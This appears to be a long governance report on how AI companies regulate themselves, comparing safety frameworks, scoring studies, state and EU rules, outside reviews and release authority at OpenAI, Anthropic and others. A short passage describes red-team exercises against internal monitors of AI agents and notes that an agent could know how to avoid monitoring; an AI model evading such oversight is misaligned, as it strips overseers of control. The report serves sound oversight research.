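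King and Lenox concluded that effective industry self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. Their data fit this conclusion but do not test it, because they studied one programme without sanctions and no similar programme with them. They contrasted that programme with the American nuclear industry, whose self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had twice passed its assessment of a member to the federal regulator. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown. The institute did not need to punish members itself because a government agency with legal powers could act on its findings.

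Responsible Care later added outside checks. Its defenders told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. Andrew King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. He also argued that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

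The evidence for outside monitoring is reasonably good, because the studies of air pollution and of buybacks found effects in the same direction in quite different settings. Neither was an experiment. In both cases the monitor was a government agency that could demand information, so the results are less informative about an outside evaluator whom a company invites in and can ask to leave. The evidence for penalties is weaker and more mixed, and does not show how large a penalty must be to change a company's behaviour.

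### Staff who believe in the rule

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) follows a government agency in a post-Communist country over a number of years, as it changed without a regulator forcing it to. The agency had adopted formal budgeting rules under which officials were supposed to base spending on systematic analysis. At first, the established officials kept using their own discretion and treated the rules as ceremonial.

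Although the agency at first produced the required analyses for show, its leaders still had to hire people trained to do them, and many of these recruits believed the analyses should guide the agency's spending. As their numbers grew, they gained influence and the older officials lost it. Eventually the formal rules began to govern spending. The change came from these recruits, whereas in the school that Tim Hallett studied, a new principal imposed the formal policy from above.

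Safety staff at an AI company could gain influence in the same way, though Tilcsik's study covers a single agency, with no similar agency for comparison, in a country where a political transition was replacing old officials anyway. The study is good evidence that such a change can happen and of the steps involved. It cannot show how often convinced staff prevail, and it offers little evidence about companies where they leave after losing a dispute.

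*Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) provides weaker support from the technology industry. It draws on interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American start-ups working with AI, including seven from healthcare companies. Most interviewees endorsed privacy rules and the values behind them, and some had adopted protections before the law required it. Those who discussed the Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medical AI mostly regarded it as slow, expensive and unfair to small firms. Some looked for loopholes or worked in areas where the rules were unclear, and one company eventually gave up products that an interviewee thought could save lives.

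The difference may come from belief, since the entrepreneurs valued personal autonomy and saw privacy law as protecting it. It may equally come from the specialist knowledge and money that each medical approval needs, whereas privacy rules are likely to apply to everyone in the same way. Winecoff and Watkins acknowledged that the second explanation could explain their result. Their sample was small, and they did not check the founders' accounts against what the companies did.

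Their interviews also include founders whose practice was more rigorous than their public message. These founders took care over data and testing but still exaggerated what their products could do, because investors and customers expected it. When one company needed an accuracy figure above 90%, it would, if necessary, count an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five guesses instead of its top three. A founder at another company included more varied data so that the model would work for more people, and the model then looked worse than competitors' models tested on easier data. A developer with demanding safety tests could also look worse than its competitors if outsiders compared only the headline results.

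### Ethics teams at technology companies

In the years before the first safety frameworks, many technology companies published principles for responsible AI and hired people to apply them. These employees mostly worked on problems like unfair treatment of different groups, toxic content and decisions that users could not understand. Today's AI developers have different products and concentrate on more severe risks, but these earlier efforts show how staff hired to carry out public commitments fared in companies organised around product launches.

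Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, conducted 25 interviews, mainly with current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting firms with at least 6,000 employees. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people between February and July 2023, at eight companies with about 300 to 300,000 employees. Most interviewees in the second study were engineers or product managers. Five were contractors or volunteers, some of them filling essential roles that their companies had underfunded.

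Colleagues were usually friendly towards the ethics staff, but few had to follow their recommendations. Product managers controlled the schedule and the budget. If an ethics worker thought a model needed better training data, the money to collect or relabel it could often come only from the product team's own budget. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. One director whose products relied heavily on automation said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

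Ethics workers had little authority, so they relied on persuasion. One looked for the most influential person on a product team and made sure that person attended when he presented his results. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told engineers that she was there to help them make a better product. Ethics workers also cited likely regulation, and used public scandals to show why the company needed them. But a reorganisation could undo months of work by moving the people they had won over. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had three bosses in three months. Staff who objected loudly to a launch thought they were risking their careers. One worker who had started his company's ethics work left because he expected that, if something went wrong, he would have to become the whistleblower, with nobody to protect him.

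Some of this work did become routine. At one company described to Ahlawat and colleagues, the ethics review began as optional, and the ethics team had to chase product teams to take part. The review later became compulsory, with support from senior leaders. At the companies with the most developed procedures, product teams had to submit test results and risk assessments before a release. Senior leaders read these closely enough to question whether the team had selected flattering data. Ethics staff could require essential changes before the launch and schedule the others for later versions. Only a small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described similar reviews, in which a committee had to approve sensitive uses of AI.

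Even where reviews were compulsory, reviewers could not always stop a product. One scientist, at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, recalled that before a major launch the team was told it had three months until the product shipped and that it did not matter what they found. Across the companies, ethics staff had much more influence over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely interfered with anyone's plans, but fixing it could take engineers away from new features or delay the launch. One team got a fairness measure added to the system engineers used to test product changes, so that it appeared automatically beside the business figures, but the team could not make anyone act on the result.

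Some ethics workers did not want that power. Several told Ahlawat and colleagues that their job was to provide accurate information and that product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. This division of labour is reasonable if the managers take the information seriously, but it also means that an ethics team can do everything its company asks without ever changing a product.

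The interviewees' belief in their work mattered because much of what they achieved depended on personal effort, but it did not make up for the lack of a mandate. The arguments they used also limited what they could achieve. Problems could get attention if they mattered to a regulator or made the product worse for many users, but others rarely became a priority. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the most basic version of a product that a company can release.

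These interviews are good evidence of how ethics staff saw their jobs, and the two groups of researchers heard very similar accounts. But the interviews are poor evidence of how much the teams changed products overall, because neither group of researchers measured products before and after a team arrived or compared them with products at companies without one. The researchers also heard far less from the managers on the other side of the disputes, who might have called some rejected recommendations impractical. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined to speak, often because of non-disclosure agreements, and their experiences may have been better or worse.

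Jobs on these teams were insecure. Several people whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs before or after they spoke, and others worried that a change of leadership or a bad year would end their work. One company laid off a senior member of its ethics staff and informally asked a volunteer to continue part of the job.

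## How the frameworks came to look alike

A published safety framework could give safety staff more authority than the ethics teams described above had, if it makes clear who must do what. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Cohere, which sells AI to other businesses, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Their frameworks follow much the same outline but differ widely in how firmly they commit the company.

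### A common outline

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine elements and records which of the twelve frameworks contain each one. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the framework. Eleven cover the protection of model weights. Capability thresholds, the timing of tests and conditions for holding back a release each appear in nine. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing, as the testers of the imaginary model Heron did.

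All nine elements appear in each of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates. xAI's framework includes six and Cohere's includes four.

The frameworks also overlap in the dangers they cover. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and models that act against their developers' intentions, while Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere focuses on problems its business customers might face, such as malware and unlawful discrimination.

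A company needs very little to qualify for METR's list. METR counts both Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having the accountability element. For Anthropic, it quotes plans for a responsible officer, anonymous reports from staff and a yearly outside review. For Google DeepMind, it quotes an aim to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk that the company has not mitigated.

### Scoring what the companies commit to

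Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure the strength of the commitments. The researchers, from the risk-management group SaferAI, drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the score.

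On each criterion, a framework scores 0% if it does not mention the subject and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Limited information scores 25%, and substantial detail with minor gaps scores 75%. A statement that the company "may consider" a measure scores lower than a commitment to take it. One researcher made the first assessment of the governance criteria and another assessed the rest. Two more researchers then checked all the scores for consistency.

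The table puts the results beside the number of METR's elements that each framework contains.

| Company | METR's elements (of 9) | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 16% |
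| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% |

The six companies with all nine elements scored between 12% and 49% on governance. The high scorers earned their points in different ways. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and 75% for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that receives its safety reports. OpenAI scored zero on both of those criteria, but 90% for its Safety Advisory Group and 90% for the board committee that oversees safety. Microsoft scored highest for internal audit, at 50%, while OpenAI, Meta and Amazon scored zero. Ten of the twelve companies did reasonably well on having a procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model.

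Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision on every criterion from any of the twelve. It would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%, the widest gap in the four areas. One explanation they offer is that companies have chosen not to adopt existing governance practices. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and audit departments, whereas methods for measuring an AI model's risk may still need to be invented. If they are right, AI developers share a technical outline but have been slower to copy the arrangements that would change their own management.

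The scores rate only the documents, so a company with strong internal controls but a brief framework would score badly. A company can also get credit for commitments it does not keep. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework included a commitment to share test results. The study also does not assess whether a threshold is sensible or an auditor is competent. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall. Other organisations rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which had a major revision in February 2026.

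The scores are low partly because of the standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. The comparison between companies is more useful than the absolute scores, because the same criteria applied to all twelve.

Most of the companies also leave themselves discretion over the most important decisions. They write that they "may consider" an action, or will take it "as appropriate", even when the action is a pause in development. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so it might not apply if a rival's model already offered the same help. Several companies promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance.

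There are reasonable grounds for this caution, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work against abilities that no model has, and a company that settled every detail now would probably get some of them wrong. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn than to helping outsiders hold them to account. The flexibility also makes it harder for employees to object to a launch, because they cannot appeal to a rule that the company "may consider" a pause when no launch can break it.

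### What other companies took from Anthropic

Anthropic's policy came first, so the later frameworks give some indication of how much other companies imitated it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 also have capability thresholds, though the labels vary. Anthropic had AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has High and Critical thresholds, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. G42's numbered levels for deployment and security measures are perhaps the closest to Anthropic's.

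Much of the organisational detail in Anthropic's policy, as it stood in May 2025, did not spread:

- No other company described an executive risk officer in comparable detail, and eight of the twelve scored zero on this criterion.
- No other company had a clear oversight body outside its board.
- Anthropic undertook to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of improvements. Naver set a three-month interval and Microsoft a six-month one, but seven companies made almost no commitment on frequency.
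- Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its own procedures. Only G42 made a similar promise.
- Anthropic alone promised not to use non-disparagement contracts in a way that could stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

Companies adopted the parts about testing models more readily than the parts that would create a senior post, bring in an outside reviewer or limit their control over employees. This fits the idea that they wanted the appearance of a framework more than its effects on management. But some of these arrangements are hard to copy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, is part of Anthropic's corporate structure, and a division of Google could not set up an equivalent without changing its relationship to the parent company.

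Similar wording is better evidence of copying than a shared idea that careful companies could reach independently. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI and Meta use the same criteria for deciding which risks to cover, including whether a risk is "net new" and whether the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". The two companies are unlikely to have arrived at such particular phrases by chance, but the match does not show whether one copied the other or both used a common source.

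Nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after METR's first comparison in August 2024, which itself came three months after the Seoul commitments. Those commitments explain part of the common outline, so that part need not have been copied from Anthropic. Firms with very different models also published within a fairly short period after a summit, as one would expect if they were seeking legitimacy. But the pledge had limited force, since six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework by the time of SaferAI's assessment.

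Companies often filled in the common outline with arrangements they already had. Amazon, which runs a large cloud-computing business, wrote nearly three pages on security, including the encryption standards it uses, and scored highest of the twelve on that subject. It placed its framework within an existing company-wide programme for responsible AI. Microsoft referred to its existing internal audit and board oversight. Cohere gave its chief scientist the final decision on whether a product is ready and noted that customers might run further tests. These arrangements are weak evidence that writing a framework changed the organisation, though they may work well, and a company is more likely to follow a rule that fits its existing procedures.

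### The people who advise the companies

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic's policy was the first example. A framework that resembles Anthropic's may therefore take its design from METR. The group has continued to shape the documents. METR's *Published company policies* offers example frameworks, described as illustrations rather than recommendations, and invites developers to ask for help. METR also knows the companies from testing their models, and its *Featured Research* lists evaluations in partnership with developers from March 2023, beginning with GPT-4 and Claude, to September 2026.

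Developers also meet in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Forum published its own account of the frameworks' common elements in 2024, and Amazon and Anthropic use the Forum to share information about threats. The Forum has also defended the argument, made in several frameworks, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Participants in such discussions could easily come to regard the same clause as normal, whether or not it is in the public interest.

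Few specialists work on these frameworks, and their roles overlap. SaferAI advised G42 on its framework and later scored it. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI helped write both the scoring study and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which proposes outside checks. METR staff also contributed to the proposal, as did Marta Ziosi, who led the comparison of frameworks with international standards and had a role in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Such overlaps are common in a new field, and the specialists' shared background helps explain why their recommendations are similar.

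Staff can also carry ideas between employers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example, and many safety researchers have worked at more than one developer. But the two companies' scores show that they rely on quite different review bodies, which suggests that this movement is not a strong influence on governance.

Standards bodies have had less influence so far, particularly on management. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the main international standards for risk management, ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, make top management accountable for managing risk and a separate body accountable for oversight. Some frameworks partly reflect this division, such as OpenAI's, with its board committee. The standards also stress that a company must allocate enough resources to the work. Most frameworks are vague about this or omit it, despite the promise companies made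 at Seoul.

Standards do not readily solve the problem either. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to assign responsibility for frontier AI in different kinds of company. Frontier models are the main product of Anthropic and OpenAI, but only one part of much larger businesses at Google, Microsoft and Meta. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years, while AI companies release new models every few months.

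### Laws about publishing and laws about organisation

No legislature had required companies to publish safety frameworks when they wrote their first ones, so law cannot directly explain why they did. Homewood and colleagues record that twelve companies had published one by May 2025, when the European code was still a draft. California enacted Senate Bill 53 later that year. Some companies may have acted early because they expected regulation or hoped to influence it.

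The effect of law is easier to see in later revisions. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework provides for yearly updates, or sooner if the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. The European code sets the same condition in almost the same words. Google DeepMind also adopted the code's distinction between assessing whether a framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. These similarities probably come from the code, although companies also took part in the discussions that produced it.

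In the same revision, Google DeepMind replaced the names of the three internal councils mentioned in version 2.0 with "appropriate governance function", which lowered its score for advisory bodies. The public therefore learned less about who reviews the company's models just as the company was adapting its framework to a legal code. The reviews did not necessarily become weaker. Under the code, companies give the European AI Office an unredacted framework but can publish a summary, so the regulator may see details that the public does not.

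#### California and New York

Most of the duties that Senate Bill 53 places on large developers concern writing and publishing. A developer must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any risk assessments of models it uses internally.

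Two parts of the law concern how a developer is organised. The framework must describe how the developer implements internal governance practices, but the developer decides what those practices are. It could comply with a powerful committee or with a single official who has other duties. The law is more specific about employees. A developer may not retaliate against certain staff who report a catastrophic danger, and a large developer must provide an anonymous channel for reports.

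A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to write cautiously, since the state could enforce each definite promise. If a developer promises two rounds of cybersecurity tests for a model like Heron, it breaks the promise by running only one, but if it promises testing "as appropriate", the state would have to prove that one round was not enough.

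Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025 and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because they considered it more comprehensive. Having two documents could let a company keep ambitious voluntary goals without risking a fine over every one of them, but a promise in the voluntary document may then have less legal force than a reader would assume.

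New York's own law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). AP reported in October 2026 that President Trump had signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state regulation of AI, on the ground that a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry.

#### The European code

The European Union's code covers more of how a company is organised. It supports the AI Act, which places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can sign the code as one way to show that they comply with the Act.

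Its eighth commitment requires signatories to define who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that the work is adequate. They must divide these responsibilities between the board or another independent body, senior executives and operational teams, along with internal and external auditors if they have them. The people responsible must have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories also undertake to promote a healthy risk culture, so that those people take a balanced approach.

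A company can comply with a duty to publish by having its lawyers and policy staff write a document, but to comply with the duty on resources it must decide how many testers and chips the work needs and, if necessary, take them from other uses. The code therefore covers several of the changes that are hardest to make and hardest for outsiders to observe. But a regulator could dispute a company's judgement of what is appropriate only if it saw budgets and records of chip use and knew enough about the work.

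#### How companies influence the rules

Companies wrote their frameworks before legislators and regulators had settled what a framework should contain, and the elements in METR's list later appeared in the law. Senate Bill 53 requires a framework to cover thresholds, outside assessment, governance and updates, and the European code covers most of the same subjects. Legislators had good reason to start from the existing frameworks, since nobody outside the companies had comparable experience of testing such models. As a result, established developers had to change less than they would have under rules designed from scratch.

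The European code also requires a framework to be at least "state-of-the-art". Regulators will partly judge this by what leading companies do, so those companies can raise or lower the standard. Clauses that compare a company's risk with its competitors' have a similar effect. Stelling and colleagues warn that if one company weakens its safeguards, the baseline for the others falls.

Some of this influence favours stronger rules. In the version of its policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without equivalent protection. It coupled this with a promise to invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate. Such a promise is unusual in a corporate policy, and it is consistent with Anthropic's argument that one company cannot safely slow down alone. However, it commits the company only to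 arguing for a rule, and an established developer may be able to afford compliance more easily than a smaller competitor.

AP reported a comparable disagreement about motives in autumn 2026. After the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, some critics thought they were trying to please investors before their companies' stock-market listings and prepare for a change in the political climate. Both explanations can be true, since a company can believe in a rule and expect to gain from it.

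### Paying outsiders to check compliance

Outsiders, and even many employees and directors, cannot tell whether a company follows its framework. Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent reviewer check this and report the findings. They distinguish this compliance review from an adequacy review, which tests whether the framework would keep risk down if staff followed it perfectly.

The researchers expect reviews to improve compliance because, in studies of other industries, employees performed better when they expected an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management. Reviews could also benefit competitors, because a company that knew a rival really was running its tests would feel less pressure to release an untested model first.

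The main objections are practical. Reviewers could leak valuable information, such as release schedules or details of security systems. One study cited in the proposal found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In a separate case, someone from Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a security review and later exploited it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. Reviews also take up managers' time, and employees who fear the consequences may censor themselves. Other industries limit these problems by vetting reviewers, logging which files they open and appointing an employee to coordinate the review.

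Homewood and colleagues describe several possible review designs that would affect a company very differently. In the least demanding, a large accounting firm examines documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place and doesn't delay any release to wait for the result. In the most demanding, accountants and technical experts inspect systems and interview staff every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas, so only this kind of review could delay Heron.

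Anthropic and G42 have committed to such reviews, which shows that developers can accept the principle. But Anthropic's promised review covers only procedures and excludes "substantive outcomes". None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and all scored zero on that criterion.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In spring 2026, an outside reviewer examined one of Anthropic's safety arguments in detail. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company concentrated on AI research, the field it understood best. Most of its automated tests were no longer useful because models already scored at the top of the scale, so it relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

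The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was a probability below 50%, so they could not indicate that they thought this was very unlikely. Five employees initially chose a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them. It afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

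METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing response as negative. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), updated in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections, adds that the survey's title and wording could have encouraged reassuring answers. METR's own experiments had made it sceptical that people could judge how much AI affects their work. The review also says Anthropic overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

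METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of customer use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Information that Anthropic shared privately also pointed towards lower risk.

The episode is good evidence that an invited reviewer can publish serious criticism. Anthropic could have vetoed publication under a nondisclosure agreement, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a veto conspicuous. METR said that in future it wanted the company to be able to redact material but not veto publication.

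There is less evidence that the review affected a business decision. METR officially began the review on 6 March 2026, when the model was already on sale, and published it on 8 May. It expected the review to lead to a correction to the report. According to its *Updates*, METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and published those reviews in October and November. Reviews that arrive two or three months after a report can improve the next report, but they cannot delay the model the report covers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but Zvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not, and recommended that it do so next time.

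Testing before release comes early enough to affect a launch, but it depends on the company's terms. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of GPT-5 and the final candidates for launch. Assessors needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything based on their work before the release. Once the model was public, they could test the released version and publish independently. OpenAI could therefore keep private any warning that came early enough to change the launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives several reasons for using outside assessors, including protection against blind spots and trust in the company's own testing. Outside assessors can protect against blind spots only if the company listens to them, but they may increase trust as long as the public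 knows they took part.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Such an evaluator should be able to see much more than someone who reads a finished report. There have been similar short exercises. In March 2026, METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October, employees of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered previously unknown weaknesses.

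This work tests whether a safeguard achieves its purpose, which a compliance review could miss. A company might run its monitoring system exactly as its framework requires and still fail to notice an agent that knows how to avoid it. Companies that want to find such faults have a good reason to invite outsiders in, because the faults also threaten their own networks.

METR also ran a broader pilot study of the risks from agents used inside AI companies, covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. This is a useful safeguard against selective publication, because readers can at least learn that something significant is missing.

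By October 2026 OpenAI had committed to embedding external assessors and was completing contracts with outside safety assessors, a spokesperson told AP. Anthropic was bringing in independent evaluators. Neither commitment by itself settles what an evaluator may inspect, whom they may tell or who can dismiss them. An embedded evaluator who may report only to the company's management lacks the regulatory backing that gave the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body much of its influence. California's employment law protections are for employees and might not cover an evaluator who works for another organisation.

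Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the US Treasury, told AP that evaluators hired or employed by a company can come under undue pressure. Independent funding would reduce that danger, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But a financially independent evaluator still needs the company's permission to return.

### The White House accord

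In late September 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed a voluntary 308-word agreement at the White House. According to AP, it calls for developers of advanced AI to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. President Trump described it as "almost a constitution" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

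Most of the signatories already had a safety framework and staff to carry it out, so the accord required little new from them. It is less detailed than the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that the earlier commitments included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. The White House did not directly answer AP's question about how it would monitor the companies.

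David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the agreement was "no substitute for hard law" and left companies a great deal of freedom. The government has other ways to put pressure on companies. After the signing, the Federal Trade Commission said it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers. The Commission can require companies to provide information, while the signatories' promise to set up monitoring teams is voluntary.

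## Who can stop a release

Outside evaluators can warn a company about a model, but only someone inside the company with authority over releases can hold it back. At OpenAI the chief executive has that authority, and at Anthropic the chief executive shares it with one other officer. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less about who decides.

### The path at OpenAI

OpenAI sets out its decision process in an appendix to its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, refers to the same appendix for the rules on deployment.

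OpenAI staff collect their test results in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report, which OpenAI acknowledges parallel Anthropic's two reports. In August 2026 outsiders had reason to wonder which staff did this work, because the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

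Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides. It also judges whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

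Leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI states this "for the avoidance of doubt" and adds that the group has no power to "filibuster". The group could ask for a second round of tests on Heron, the imaginary coding model, but it could not delay the launch by withholding its recommendation.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the appendix does not require the committee to approve a launch beforehand. If the directors objected only after a launch, OpenAI could still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but customers would already have used it and executives would have to take back a product they had already sold.

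OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. An engineer could therefore learn that the chief executive had overruled the group, and raise a concern. The public is less likely to find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead with major releases, but not the group's recommendation.

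The group also recommends changes to the framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them. The chief executive can therefore approve both a release and a change to the rule that would have prevented it. The 2026 document adds a requirement that OpenAI present material updates to the framework to the board committee and the directors of its Irish subsidiary, and publish its reasons within 30 days. The directors receive these updates "for oversight", which does not include a right to reject them.

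### The paths at the other companies

At Anthropic, staff assess the model, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic had already committed to having a Responsible Scaling Officer in the 2025 version of its policy. If the chief executive and the officer must agree, the officer can stop a release by refusing, which no member of OpenAI's advisory group can do.

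Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision to go ahead that is based partly on a marginal risk assessment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. An executive who wants to launch can nearly always argue that a rival has a similar model, so this requirement applies where commercial pressure is likely to be strongest.

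The trust gained further powers in April 2026. It can now request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic must get its approval for the choice of reviewers and brief it regularly. These powers help the trust find out about problems, but none of them lets it stop an ordinary release.

Google DeepMind's framework named the company's councils until version 3.0. Version 2.0, from February 2025, listed three that might review and approve the company's plan for a model that had reached an alert threshold: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The word "approve" suggests that a council could refuse. But the three were only examples, so a reader could not tell which of them would handle a given model.

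Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the research or product teams concerned review the assessment of remaining risk, as do reviewers from several disciplines when needed. A leadership team then asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the release. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the least detail about who can stop a release. xAI planned to name a "risk owner" for each main area of danger, such as weapons or cyberattacks, but did not explain who would settle a disagreement between a risk owner and the people waiting to launch.

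The table follows the 2026 policy for Anthropic and the 2025 frameworks for the other companies.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Company staff, with outside assessors for some models | Company staff, with outside assessors for some models | Company staff, with outside assessors for some models | Company staff, with outside experts where appropriate | Company staff |
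| Who writes the assessment | Staff, in two reports | Staff, in a risk report | Staff | Staff | No author named |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal and outside reviewers | Councils, named until version 3.0 | Reviewers from several disciplines, as needed | Risk owners |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate governance function" | A leadership team | Nobody named |
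| Who can overrule | The board | The board and trust, whose approval some decisions need | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Who is told afterwards | Board committee, staff who ask, and the public in part | Board, trust, and the public in part | The public in part, and governments in some cases | The public in part | The public in part |

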